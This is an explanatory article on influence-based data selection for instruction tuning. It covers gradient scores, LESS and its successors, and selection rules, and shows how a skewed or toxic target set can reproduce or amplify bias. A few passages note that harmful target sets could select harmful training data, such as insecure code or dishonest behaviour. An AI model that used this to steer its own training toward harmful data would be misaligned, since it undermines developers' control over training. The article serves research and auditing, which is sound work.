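# Influence-Based Data Selection for Instruction Tuning: Bias, Toxic Content, Private Data and the Checks Against Them

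## Choosing instruction-tuning data with a target set

Influence-based data selection is a method for choosing the examples on which to train a language model. A developer starts with a large, mixed stock of training examples and a small set of examples of the task at which the model should improve. For each item in the stock, an algorithm estimates how much training on it would improve the model's results on the small set. The developer then trains only on the items with the highest estimates. This saves computing time and sometimes produces a better model than training on everything. The small set, which in some experiments has fewer than ten examples, determines which thousands of examples the model learns from. If the small set is unbalanced or offensive, the selected training data may be too.

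### Instruction tuning, loss and gradient

A language model first learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. It can then continue a passage fluently but does not reliably do what a user asks. Instruction tuning, a later and much shorter stage of training, addresses this. Developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses, such as a question with its answer or a request for a summary with the summary.

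For each pair, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. The loss on the pair is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. The negative logarithm is about 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and about 2.3 for a token with probability 0.1, so a low loss means the model already assigns high probabilities to the response's tokens.

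The model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The gradient of the loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. A training step on an example moves the parameters slightly in the direction opposite to the gradient, which lowers the loss on that example. Because all examples share the same parameters, the step also changes the loss on other examples. Training on long division might lower the loss on fractions and raise it on translation. Influence-based selection is an attempt to predict these effects before training.

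### The pool, the target set and the budget

The large stock of examples to choose from is called the candidate pool. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method that most later work builds on or uses for comparison. Its pool is typical, with about 270,000 examples from four public datasets: 100,000 from FLAN V2, which recasts older language-processing tasks as instructions, 100,000 with written-out reasoning, and the rest from Dolly and OpenAssistant, which people wrote from scratch.

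The target set, which other papers call the validation set or query set, is a small set of examples that represents the ability the developer wants. Xia and colleagues took theirs from three benchmarks, or standard tests. For MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, they used five examples per subject, 285 in all. For BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, they used 69. For TyDiQA, a test of question answering in nine languages, they used nine, one per language. Each subject, task or language is a subtask of the target set.

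The budget is the number or share of pool examples that the developer may select, and the chosen examples form the selected subset. At the 5% budget in *LESS*, the subset has roughly 13,500 examples, which is about 1,500 for each target example in the TyDiQA experiment. *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) still uses similar proportions, selecting the top 5% of a pool with target sets of 9, 81 and 285 examples.

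One might ask why developers don't simply train on the target set. Xia and colleagues tried it, and performance dropped drastically.

Training on a fraction of the pool is partly a practical choice. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* that the quality of available text varies and that filtering reduces the cost and carbon footprint of training. Extra data can also hurt performance. Xia and colleagues suspect that a mixed pool contains examples that are irrelevant or damaging for any particular task. On TyDiQA, Llama-2-7B scored 56.2 after training on the LESS subset, 54.0 after training on the whole pool and 52.7 after training on a random 5%. On MMLU, however, it scored higher with the whole pool (51.6) than with the LESS subset (50.2). Xia and colleagues' main results cover nine pairings of model and benchmark, and in five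 of them the subset selected using the model's own gradients gave a higher score than the full pool.

Later tests are similarly mixed. *Let the Target Select for Itself* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used the newer Llama-3.2-3B and averaged results over four pools. LESS had a large advantage over random choice on TyDiQA (59.7 against 48.1) but none on MMLU. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) used the LESS pool again, with Llama-3.1-8B, and reported that a method that accounts for interactions between selected examples beat LESS on six of seven tasks. The gains are therefore real but depend heavily on the task, and where they are small, a developer has little reason to accept the risks of targeting.

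### Influence

The direct way to measure a training example's influence on a test example is to train the model twice, with the training example and without it, and compare the loss on the test example. The influence is positive if the loss is lower when the training example is included. Measuring this for every example in a pool of 270,000 would take 270,000 additional training runs, so practical methods estimate influence instead.

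The question predates modern machine learning. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) traces it to robust statistics, the study of how far unusual data can distort a result. Statisticians in the 1970s worried about outliers in linear regression, where a single point can tilt the fitted line so much that it fits the other points badly.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions from statistics to modern machine learning. They used calculus to estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training example counted very slightly more, rather than if it were deleted. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, their estimates closely matched the results of removing examples and retraining. Their derivation assumes that training has reached a single best fit, which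 large neural networks rarely come close to doing. Koh and Liang found the estimates informative even when this assumption fails, but the calculation also needs second derivatives of the loss, which take a lot of computation for large models.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a different method, TracIn, which follows the training process itself. Each step that uses a given training example slightly changes the loss on the test example. The training example's influence is the sum of these changes, with falls counted as positive and rises as negative. For example, if a training example is used in three steps and the test loss falls by 0.02, rises by 0.005 and falls by 0.01, its influence is 0.025. If each step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up exactly to the total fall in the test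 loss.

Recording every step is impractical, so TracIn works from a few saved copies of the model and compares gradients. When the gradients of two examples point in broadly the same direction, a small step that lowers the loss on one also lowers it on the other. To test this as a way of finding errors in data, Pruthi and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of an image dataset and ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. More than 80% of the wrong labels were in the first fifth of the ranking, while two earlier methods, including Koh and Liang's, found fewer than half at the same point.

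The two approaches can disagree. If a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one changes almost nothing, so a deletion-based measure gives each copy a low score, while TracIn counts both as influential. Counting both copies is useful for explaining a prediction, but it can be a problem when choosing data, because both may rank highly even though the second teaches the model little. Xia and colleagues list this among the limitations of LESS.

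Pruthi and colleagues also observed that TracIn can score an example that was never in the training data, by estimating what would have happened had the model trained on it. This made it possible to use influence to select training data as well as to diagnose its effects. Xia and colleagues do a short warm-up run on a random 5% of the pool and save the model at several points. They then give every pool example an influence score, which is the similarity between its gradient, adjusted for the training algorithm, and the gradients of the target set. The score only estimates the example's effect on target-set loss, and Xia and colleagues note that a lower loss does not always bring higher accuracy on the task.

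*LESSER* (2026) extends gradient-based selection beyond instruction tuning to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to choosing a teacher model whose answers a smaller model will imitate.

### How targeted selection differs from quality filtering

Albalak and colleagues describe every selection method as having two parts: a utility function that assigns a number to each example, and a selection mechanism that uses those numbers to select which examples to keep. General quality filters and targeted methods differ in their utility functions but can share the same selection mechanism.

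A quality filter rates each example on its own clarity, correctness or difficulty, without a target set. Superfiltering, for example, uses the small model GPT-2 to rate how difficult each instruction is to follow. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), those ratings correlate highly with the ratings of much larger models, so the small model can choose data for a larger one. A quality filter would rank the same pool identically for a developer building a legal assistant and one building a maths tutor, whereas a targeted method would rank it differently because each developer would supply a different target set.

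Quality filters have biases that come from the rating model. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on selecting programming data, warns that if the rating model undervalues certain programming styles, languages or user communities, the filter may reproduce that bias at scale. *Task--Specificity Score* (2026) raises the same possibility for dialects and demographic topics. Targeted selection has the same problem because it also relies on a model to compute the scores and on a pool with its own imbalances. The target set is an additional source of bias, and even a very small one can strongly affect which data are selected.

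It is also hard to predict which training examples a method will select for a given target example. Xia and colleagues looked at the top choices for a single Bengali question from TyDiQA. Two simpler methods, one matching words and the other matching the model's internal representations, returned Bengali examples from unrelated tasks, including hate speech detection. LESS returned an English example of the same task, answering a question from a passage. A developer would hope for this result, but it means that someone who reads only the target set may guess wrongly about the selected subset.

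### How the concern arose

In its two-sentence impact statement, *LESS* states that the work has many potential societal consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Elsewhere, the paper mentions toxicity as something a modified version of the method might help reduce.

By 2026, papers on data selection had become more specific about its risks. *Aligning the Query Space* (2026) warns that selection can over-represent dominant clusters of data, under-sample minority ones and keep harmful content. *PRISM* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) warns that poorly specified target examples may amplify bias and exclude useful minority patterns, and that malicious users could strengthen harmful behaviour by choosing harmful targets.

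Yang and colleagues give the most direct warning in their impact statement for TACS (Target-Aligned Candidate Selection), a successor to LESS. TACS trains briefly on the target set and then favours pool examples whose loss has fallen. They reason that the selected data necessarily reflects the target set's properties, so if that set contains societal biases, skewed demographic representation or toxic content, the selection may favour pool examples that reinforce them. They ask developers to document where target sets come from and to audit the selected subset before the final training run.

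This is an inference from how the method works. The paper's main experiments measure accuracy, resistance to wrong labels and the amount of computation needed, and do not test a biased or toxic target set. Lin and colleagues ran a closer test. They built a target set around dishonest behaviour, scored training data that included deliberately harmful examples such as wrong maths and insecure code, and removed the top scorers instead of keeping them. Across twenty settings, a harmful example outranked a harmless one about 66% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. A developer who kept the top scorers would therefore select a disproportionate share of harmful examples, though the signal is modest.

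One harm of choosing data this way is skew, where the selected subset represents some languages, subjects or groups of people much more than others. Another is a narrow fit to benchmarks. The target examples in *LESS* come from the same benchmarks later used to grade the model, so selection may favour the form of the test over the ability it is meant to measure.

Toxic, private or copyrighted material can enter through either collection. *Task--Specificity Score* notes that public instruction datasets may contain toxic text, stereotypes, sensitive information and text under licensing restrictions. A score that measures only usefulness for the target does not account for any of these. The target set raises a separate privacy question when it is not a public benchmark. Xia and colleagues suggest that LESS could one day adapt a model to the context and demonstrations that its users provide,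 in which case the target set would consist of what those users had typed.

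## How influence scores are computed and turned into a training set

An influence score starts from a prediction of how far the model's loss on a target example will fall if the model trains for one step on a pool example. Computing this prediction requires only the gradients of the two examples.

### From one training step to a score

Write θ for the model's parameters, x for a pool example and z for a target example. L(z, θ) is the loss on z, and g(x) and g(z) are the gradients of the loss on each example. The simplest training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a step on x by changing the parameters to

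θ′ = θ − η g(x)

where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Over a small enough step, the loss on z changes almost in a straight line. Its change is roughly the gradient g(z) times the change in the parameters, added up over all the parameters. Mathematicians call this a first-order Taylor expansion, and it gives

L(z, θ′) − L(z, θ) ≈ g(z) · (θ′ − θ) = −η g(z) · g(x)

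The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A positive inner product means that training on x should lower the loss on z. For example, in a model with only two parameters, a target gradient of (1, 0) and a pool gradient of (3, 3) have an inner product of 1 × 3 + 0 × 3 = 3, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 should lower the target loss by about 0.3.

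A training run usually passes over its data several times, and each pass is an epoch. Xia and colleagues add up the predicted falls, one for each epoch:

influence of x on z = sum over epochs i of ηᵢ gᵢ(z) · gᵢ(x)

Here gᵢ is the gradient at the model state saved after epoch i, and ηᵢ is the average learning rate during that epoch. Learning rates decline over a run, so without averaging, an example could score highly just because it came up early. Training steps also use a batch of examples at once, 128 in the experiments, but to first order this divides every example's contribution by the same number and leaves the ranking unchanged.

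The formula may be inaccurate because it sums over only a few saved states and gradients change between them, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. It is also circular, because it needs saved states from a training run whose data the scores are supposed to choose. LESS gets around this by taking saved states from a warm-up run on a random part of the pool, on the assumption that gradients in the real run will be similar.

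The result is a different quantity from the influence functions of Koh and Liang. Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, used influence functions to remove unhelpful examples from a set of worked maths problems. Their formula is

influence of x = −∇f(θ\*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ\*)

where θ\* is the parameters at the end of training, f is the outcome of interest and ∇ marks a gradient. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and its inverse accounts for how the best fit would shift if x counted for more. The gradient sum has no such term. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that it supports "what if" reasoning about one step at a time, not about the whole run. A high score therefore means that a step on this example should help a model in roughly this state. It doesn't mean that the finished model would be worse without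 the example.

### The LESS procedure

Xia and colleagues ran the warm-up on 5% of the pool for four epochs and saved the model after each one. Skipping the warm-up produced worse subsets.

A gradient for Llama-2-7B has about seven billion entries, far too many to store for every pool example. LESS shrinks it in two stages. The first is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way of training large models with fewer resources, which freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices instead. These had 135 million entries for Llama-2-7B, about 2% of the model's size. LESS then multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix of random +1s and −1s, which reduces it to 8,192 numbers. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, random projections like this often approximately preserve inner products, and the score depends on the gradients only through these inner products. Projecting to 1,024 numbers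 lowered the average result on the three benchmarks only from 49.7 to 48.4.

The derivation above assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with the Adam algorithm. For each parameter, Adam keeps running averages of recent gradients (m) and of their squares (v). It moves the parameter in proportion to m/√(v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Parameters with a history of large gradients get relatively smaller steps. LESS therefore replaces g(x) with Γ(x), the step Adam would take on x given the averages stored during the warm-up run. The target example keeps its ordinary gradient because the model never takes a step on it.

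The correction makes a modest difference. In a test with a warm-up run on the entire pool, subsets chosen with the Adam version averaged 50.5 across the benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for those chosen with plain gradients. On TyDiQA, the plain version scored slightly higher.

Xia and colleagues store the shrunken Adam steps for the whole pool in what they call a gradient datastore. It holds 8,192 numbers for each of about 270,000 examples at each of four saved states, for a total of 17.7 gigabytes. Filling it took 48 hours on a single A100, a processor widely used for AI. Nothing in the store depends on the target set, so a developer can reuse it to try any number of targets, well chosen or not, with little extra computation. The selection itself takes less than a minute.

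To score the pool, LESS averages the target gradients within each subtask. At each of the four saved states, it compares this average with each pool example's Adam step, then adds up the four results, weighted by learning rate. This gives each pool example one score per subtask, or 57 scores for MMLU. LESS keeps only the highest, so an example that helps only with astronomy can still rank near the top. The top-scoring 5% of the pool becomes the selected subset.

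### Why short examples score too highly

LESS does not use the inner product from the derivation for its comparison, because Xia and colleagues found that it filled the subset with very short examples.

The loss is an average over the response's tokens, so the gradient is too. The gradients for different tokens point in partly different directions, and they cancel out more as the number of tokens grows. Long responses therefore tend to have small gradients, and their Adam steps shrink in the same way. An inner product grows with the size of the gradients, so the highest scores go mostly to short responses.

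Responses in a random subset averaged 105 tokens. When Xia and colleagues selected by inner product, the average fell to 11 tokens for MMLU, 20 for TyDiQA and 19 for BBH. On TyDiQA and BBH, a model trained on the selected subset did slightly worse than one trained on random data. The researchers reason that a model trained only on short responses cannot learn to write long ones.

Their remedy is cosine similarity, which is the inner product divided by the sizes of both vectors. It ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. Take the target gradient (1, 0) again, with two candidates, (3, 3) and (1, 0.2):

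| Candidate gradient | Inner product with (1, 0) | Size | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 3 | 4.24 | 0.71 |
| (1, 0.2) | 1 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The inner product ranks (3, 3) first because that update is large, even though half of it goes to the second parameter, which has no effect on the target loss. Cosine similarity ranks (1, 0.2) first because nearly all of that update is in the useful direction.

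With cosine similarity, the average response length rose to 15 tokens for MMLU, 44 for TyDiQA and 101 for BBH, and results on all three improved by about three to four points. The responses in the MMLU subset stayed short, perhaps because its answers are single letters.

Cosine similarity departs from the derivation, however. According to the first-order prediction, a step on (3, 3) would lower the target loss three times as much as a step on (1, 0.2), and cosine similarity discards that information. Xia and colleagues justify using it by its results. They suggest that the proper solution would be to choose individual tokens to train on rather than whole examples, but this required too much computation when they wrote.

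### The original results and their limits

LESS dates from early 2024, and its experiments used models that are now old. The table gives Llama-2-7B's scores after training on the full pool and on 5% of it chosen by each of four methods.

| Benchmark | Random 5% | Word matching (BM25) | Internal representations (RDS) | LESS | Whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 | 47.6 | 45.0 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
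| TyDiQA | 52.7 | 52.7 | 46.8 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| BBH | 38.9 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 41.5 | 43.2 |

LESS beat random choice by 2.6 to 3.7 points here, and neither of the simpler methods came close. Its advantage was smaller elsewhere, such as 0.6 points with Llama-2-13B on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a model trained on a LESS subset scored 21.0, while one trained on the whole pool scored 30.5. Xia and colleagues explain that the pool contained many examples similar to GSM8K, and that keeping only 5% of the pool discarded most of them.

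LESS chose mainly from FLAN V2 for MMLU and mainly from the examples with written-out reasoning for BBH. For TyDiQA it strongly favoured Dolly, which supplies only about 15,000 of the pool's 270,000 examples. The preference for Dolly makes sense because Dolly, like TyDiQA, has many questions about a given passage. Xia and colleagues also read some of the lowest-scoring examples and found no pattern that would explain why they should harm the target task.

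Influence scores computed with one model can also be used to select training data for another. Subsets selected with Llama-2-7B worked well for training Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which comes from another developer. But subsets selected with Pythia, a family of smaller and weaker models, did no better than random data when used to train Llama-2-7B.

One limitation that Xia and colleagues acknowledge is that duplicates receive equal scores, which Hammoudeh and Lowd trace to the use of saved states. A record of every training step would almost certainly give the copies different scores, because the model trains on them at different steps, but the scores would average out to the same value over many runs. Recording more steps therefore wouldn't solve the problem, and the developer needs a selection rule that accounts for what is already in the subset.

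The other limitation is that a lower loss need not mean better answers. Benchmarks usually check the answer a model generates, while the loss measures the probability it assigns to a reference answer, and the two can disagree, especially when the answer is long. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) sorted a pool into ten bands by similarity to the target set and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each band. When they measured similarity with LESS gradients, the target loss rose steadily from the closest band to the farthest, as the derivation predicts. This did not happen with two other similarity measures that need less compute. Yet in the closest band, one of those measures gave better results than LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. The gradient score therefore works as designed, but it is an imperfect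 substitute for a measure of whether training examples lead to correct answers.

### Rules for turning scores into a subset

The same scores can produce very different training sets, depending on the selection rule. Suppose the target set has one question in Finnish and one in Swahili, and we can select two examples from a pool of four.

| Pool example | Score for Finnish | Score for Swahili | Average | Maximum |
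|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| S | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.6 |

One selection rule averages each example's scores across the target set and takes the examples with the highest averages, here R and P. Many methods instead average the target gradients first and compare each example with that average, which has a similar effect. This rule favors examples that are moderately useful for every target, and it ranks S last even though S is the best match for Swahili.

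**Maximum over target examples.** This rule gives each pool example its highest score across the target examples, then selects the pool examples that rank highest. It selects P and Q, both of which help only with Finnish. If the matches for one target example happen to score higher than the rest, they can therefore fill the whole selection. LESS averages scores within each subtask and takes the maximum across subtasks. TyDiQA has one target example per language, so there LESS takes the maximum over nine examples. Nayak and colleagues, who call the rule "doubly greedy", suspect that it picks examples close to only some of the target set.

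**Greedy round-robin** cycles through the target examples, adding the pool example with the highest score for each. It picks P for Finnish and S for Swahili. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* that this method worked best in pilot experiments. To build one subset for several tasks, they give each pool example its highest score within each task and cycle through the tasks. Every target example gets an equal number of turns, which protects rare languages but also gives a mistaken or offensive target example as much weight as any other. The method also keeps adding examples for a target after the good matches have run out.

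**Optimal transport.** This rule comes from a branch of mathematics that studies the cheapest way to move material from one set of places to another. In the version by Liu, Karbasi and Rekatsinas (2024), in *TSDS*, each of M target examples starts with a probability of 1/M and must send all of it to pool examples. Sending probability farther costs more, where distance can mean dissimilarity in gradients or in meaning. If cost were the only concern, each target example would send everything to its nearest neighbour, so the formula adds a penalty for concentrating probability:

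minimise (α/C) × (total transport cost) + (1 − α) × (penalty for concentration)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance, and C is a scaling constant. With the simplest penalty, the solution divides each target example's probability equally among its K nearest pool examples, and α helps determine K. If K is 2 in the example above, Finnish's half is split between P and Q, and Swahili's between R and S, so each pool example gets a probability of one quarter. The developer then draws the subset at random according to these probabilities.

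Liu and colleagues also deal with duplicates. If 100 of a target example's nearest neighbours are copies of one text, that text receives 100 times the probability of any other neighbour. The second version of their method estimates the density of the pool around each example and reduces that example's weight accordingly. A text that appears three times has an estimated density of 3, so each copy counts as a third of an example. Results held steady when they repeated 1% of the pool's examples up to 1,000 times.

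Versions differ in whether each target example must send a fixed share. Nayak and colleagues let target examples send more or less than their share, so that outliers in the target set count for less. However, distances alone don't show whether an outlier is an error or, say, the only example of a rare language. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Threat Intelligence Instruction Tuning*, keep the shares fixed. They select training data for cybersecurity analysis, which combines several skills, and want the subset to cover all of them.

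#### Penalties and quotas

Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*, tackle duplicates more directly. Their method, QSGS, builds the subset one example at a time. At each step it adds the pool example with the largest value of

relevance to the target set − 2λ × (total similarity to the examples already chosen)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Relevance is the sum of the example's influence scores over the target set. Similarity between two pool examples is one plus the cosine of their gradients, weighted by learning rate, so an exact copy incurs twice the penalty of an unrelated example, and an example with the opposite gradient incurs none. The second copy of a text can thus fall far down the ranking once the first is in.

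The penalty matters most when the budget is small, because each redundant example takes up a larger share of it. Zhao and colleagues test a budget of 0.5%, or 1,350 examples from a pool of 270,000, and report better results than LESS. QSGS also looks for directions in the target gradients that the subset doesn't cover and uses the warm-up model to generate new examples that cover them. These examples come from neither the pool nor the target set, so checking those two would not be enough to find problems in the training data.

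A developer can also impose quotas, and *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better* (Su, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) shows why they might be needed. Su and colleagues mixed 5,000 maths problems from GSM8K with 5,000 general instructions from Dolly and used GSM8K as the target. The 1,000 highest-scoring examples were all maths problems in every run, yet the model trained on them scored 13 points lower on a maths test than one trained on a random subset. Su and colleagues attribute this to the subset being too narrow in both source and length. They then required equal numbers from each source and, within each source, from four bands of prompt length. With these quotas, the model scored about 12 points higher than with random selection.

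The scores in that experiment were nearly the same in both cases, and only the selection rule determined whether the subset was harmful or useful. The pool was small and had just two sources, so the size of the effect may differ in larger mixtures.

### Cheaper ways to compute the scores

LESS spends most of its computation on calculating a gradient for every pool example. Ivison and colleagues wanted to test it on a pool of 5.8 million examples, but this would have taken more compute than they had. Their alternative, RDS+, compares the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading a text. RDS+ runs the model forwards on each example but skips the backward pass, which produces the gradient and takes more computation. It measures resemblance rather than influence, though it gave better results than LESS on average in their smaller experiments.

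#### Train on Validation

*Train on Validation (ToV)* (Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu, 2025) estimates influence without computing a gradient for each example. It relies on the symmetry of the inner product g(z) · g(x), which means that a step on x lowers the loss on z by about as much as a step of the same size on z lowers the loss on x. In the earlier example, where the target gradient is (1, 0), the pool example's gradient is (3, 3) and the learning rate is 0.1, a step on either one lowers the loss on the other by about 0.3.

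The symmetry allows a much simpler procedure. Instead of asking how each pool example would affect the target set, the developer trains on the target set once and sees which pool examples change:

1. Train the model for an epoch on a small random part of the pool.
2. Record the loss on every remaining pool example.
3. Train for one epoch on the target set, at a tenth of the learning rate.
4. Record the losses again and score each pool example by the change.
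5. Repeat for several epochs, each time continuing from the model in step 1, and average the scores.

The score can count all changes, only improvements, or the size of a change in either direction. The last option departs from the derivation because it also gives higher scores to examples that the model has become worse at predicting.

Short examples are a problem here too, because their scores average over fewer tokens and vary more, so more of them land at the top by chance. Jain and colleagues divide the pool into ten equal groups by length and take the same number of top scorers from each. In their main experiments, they fill half of the subset with these top scorers and choose the other half at random to increase variety.

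In tests with Llama-3-8B, this method usually gave a lower loss on new target data than the methods it was compared with, including LESS. But the target set had 1,024 examples, while the LESS experiments used only nine for TyDiQA, so the result is weak evidence of how the method works with a handful of target examples. TACS, the successor to LESS described earlier, uses the same basic idea.

#### Faster gradients

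Other recent methods still use gradients but need less computation to get them. Su and colleagues reuse stored gradients after the model has trained a little further. In their tests, the old gradients ranked examples in nearly the correct order, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99, but using them alone missed 10% to 22% of the examples that a full recalculation would have chosen. Recomputing gradients for only the top 30% of the pool selected the same top 1,000 examples as a full recalculation in every setting, in under a third of the time.

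*LESSER* uses only the gradient of the model's final layer, which turns hidden states into probabilities for the next token. For each token in a response, this gradient is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, multiplied by the hidden state. Both are available after the forward pass, so the method needs no backward pass. It also skips the warm-up run. Extracting the features took about 3 hours for a pool of roughly 197,000 examples, compared with 56 hours for LESS.

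Across four models, five tasks and three budgets, the results of LESSER and LESS differed by 1.3 points on average. Yet when each method chose 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, only about 360 appeared in both subsets. *LESSER*'s explanation is that batches of these different examples still push the model in partly similar directions. The typical similarity was 0.53 between two batches from the same LESS subset, 0.29 between a LESSER batch and a LESS batch, and about zero for a random batch. Two methods can therefore score about the same on a benchmark while training the model on almost entirely different text, so a developer who has checked one subset for harmful or private material would have to check the other from scratch.

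## How a skewed target set skews the training set

In the multilingual experiment described above, LESS used nine target examples, one per language, to choose about 13,500 training examples. Each question therefore had to represent everything the developer wanted in its language. If a question's subject, dialect or answer format was unusual, no other question in that language could offset it. In the MMLU experiment, one odd example made up only a fifth of its subject's average.

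The target set matters most when the developer selects a small share of the pool. A developer who selects the whole pool gets the pool's own mixture, whatever the target set contains. Nayak and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on subsets of 500 to 10,000 examples and tested it on MMLU-Pro. As the subsets grew, the difference in loss between models trained on LESS subsets and models trained on random ones shrank.

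They also prove an upper bound on the loss on the real task after training on a selected subset. Its terms include the distance from the subset to the target set and the distance from the target set to the real task. Distance is measured as in optimal transport, by how far the examples in one collection must move to match the other. The choice of subset directly affects only the first distance. If 80% of the target examples are in American English but half of the users write in Indian English, a better selection rule brings the subset closer to the wrong mixture. The bound therefore explains why better selection can't repair an unrepresentative target set, but it gives no numerical guarantee here because the proof assumes a simpler loss than a language model's and far more than nine target examples.

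### Reproduction and amplification

A selected subset that is as skewed as the target set reproduces the skew, and one that is more skewed amplifies it. Which happens depends heavily on the selection rule, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose the examples come from two groups, A and B, such as two dialects. In a model with two parameters, every A example has the gradient (1, 0) and every B example has the gradient (0, 1). The gradients are perpendicular, so a training step on an A example doesn't reduce the loss on B examples. The target set has eight A examples and two B examples. The pool has 50,000 of each, and the selection budget is 5,000 examples.

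If the developer averages the target gradients, the average is (0.8, 0.2), with a length of about 0.82. The cosine similarity with this average is 0.8/0.82 = 0.97 for every A candidate and 0.2/0.82 = 0.24 for every B candidate. Selecting the top scorers therefore gives 5,000 A examples and no B examples, so an 80% majority in the target set becomes 100% of the training data. The result would be the same with only 51 A examples in a target set of 100, because every A candidate would score 0.72 and every B candidate 0.69.

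This happens because the rule scores each candidate without accounting for the others. The 5,000th A example gets the same score as the first, even though by then the model has probably learned most of what it can from A examples.

Greedy round-robin gives A eight of every ten turns, so the subset has 4,000 A examples and 1,000 B examples, the same 80/20 split as the target set. Optimal transport with fixed shares produces the same split because the two B target examples must account for 20% of the total probability.

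If the developer labels A and B as separate subtasks, LESS keeps each candidate's highest score across the subtasks. Every A candidate scores 1 for A and every B candidate scores 1 for B, so they all tie. The 80/20 split in the target set no longer affects the selection, which depends instead on other differences between the examples and on how many of each type the pool contains.

The table shows the share of A examples in the subset for three pools. The last row applies if the developer breaks ties at random.

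| Selection rule | 50,000 A, 50,000 B | 3,000 A, 50,000 B | 50,000 A, 500 B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the averaged target set | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Greedy round-robin | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| A and B as separate subtasks | 50% | 6% | 99% |

In the middle column, the first two rules use up the A examples and fill the remaining places with B, so the subset is less skewed than the target set. In the last column, round-robin runs out of B examples and fills B's remaining turns with A examples, which amplifies the skew. With separate subtasks, the subset has the same proportions as the pool.

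Exact ties are unlikely in practice. If A candidates matched their group's average slightly better than B candidates matched theirs, A could fill the subset again, so the maximum rule may still serve only some of the target examples. Subtasks also protect only the groups the developer has labelled. If each language is a subtask with several target examples, LESS still averages the dialects within a language, which favours the most common dialect.

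### How overlap, noise and redundancy change the result

The gradients of real groups are not perpendicular. Two people who ask for a summary in different dialects want much the same thing from the model, so their gradients should have a lot in common. If the cosine similarity between A and B gradients is 0.9, A scores about 0.996 against the averaged target set and B scores about 0.935. Scores vary within each group, so some B examples will outrank many A examples. Without that variation, A would still fill the subset.

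The result then depends on the size of the gap between the groups' average scores relative to the spread of scores within each group. The next table is for a pool with equal numbers of A and B, where the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread. The gap is given in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread.

| Gap between average scores | Share of A in the top 5% | Share of A in the top 0.5% |
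|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 65% | 71% |
| 0.6 standard deviations | 78% | 86% |
| 1.0 standard deviation | 90% | 96% |

The same 80% target set could thus produce a subset that is less, about equally or more skewed, and a developer can't tell which from the target set alone. A smaller budget increases the skew in every row, because the far end of the bell curve contains proportionally more of the favoured group.

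Little is known about where real social groups would fall in this table. For the Bengali question that Xia and colleagues examined, LESS chose an English example. The Bengali question asked when Bengal was divided, and the English one asked in which year researchers demonstrated a quantum computer, so both answers are years. A single example is weak evidence, but it suggests that language sometimes matters less than the type of question, and that a target set full of date questions might skew the subset more than one full of Bengali.

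Methods such as TACS, which score pool examples by how far their loss falls during training on the target set, have another source of amplification. Yang and colleagues show, for a simplified linear model, that a short training run mostly captures what the model learns fastest. A larger group can be learned faster because it contributes more to the average gradient. Suppose the loss on each group depends on its own parameter and grows with the square of that parameter's distance from its best value. With an 80/20 target set, the loss on B falls by only 33% in the time the loss on A takes to fall by 80%. If training lasts ten times as long, both losses fall by at least 98%. A longer run therefore narrows the gap in scores, although A stays slightly ahead.

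A penalty for redundancy, such as the one in QSGS, works in the opposite direction. In the 80/20 example, an A candidate starts with a relevance of 8 and a B candidate with a relevance of 2. Each chosen example lowers the score by 4λ for candidates from its own group and by 2λ for candidates from the other group. QSGS therefore selects only A examples until A is ahead by 3/λ, then alternates between the groups. With a budget of 5,000, the subset is all A if λ is 0.0005, 80% A if λ is 0.001 and 65% A if λ is 0.002. In this example, λ is meant to control duplicates but also determines whether the method amplifies, reproduces or reduces the skew.

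### What experiments have measured

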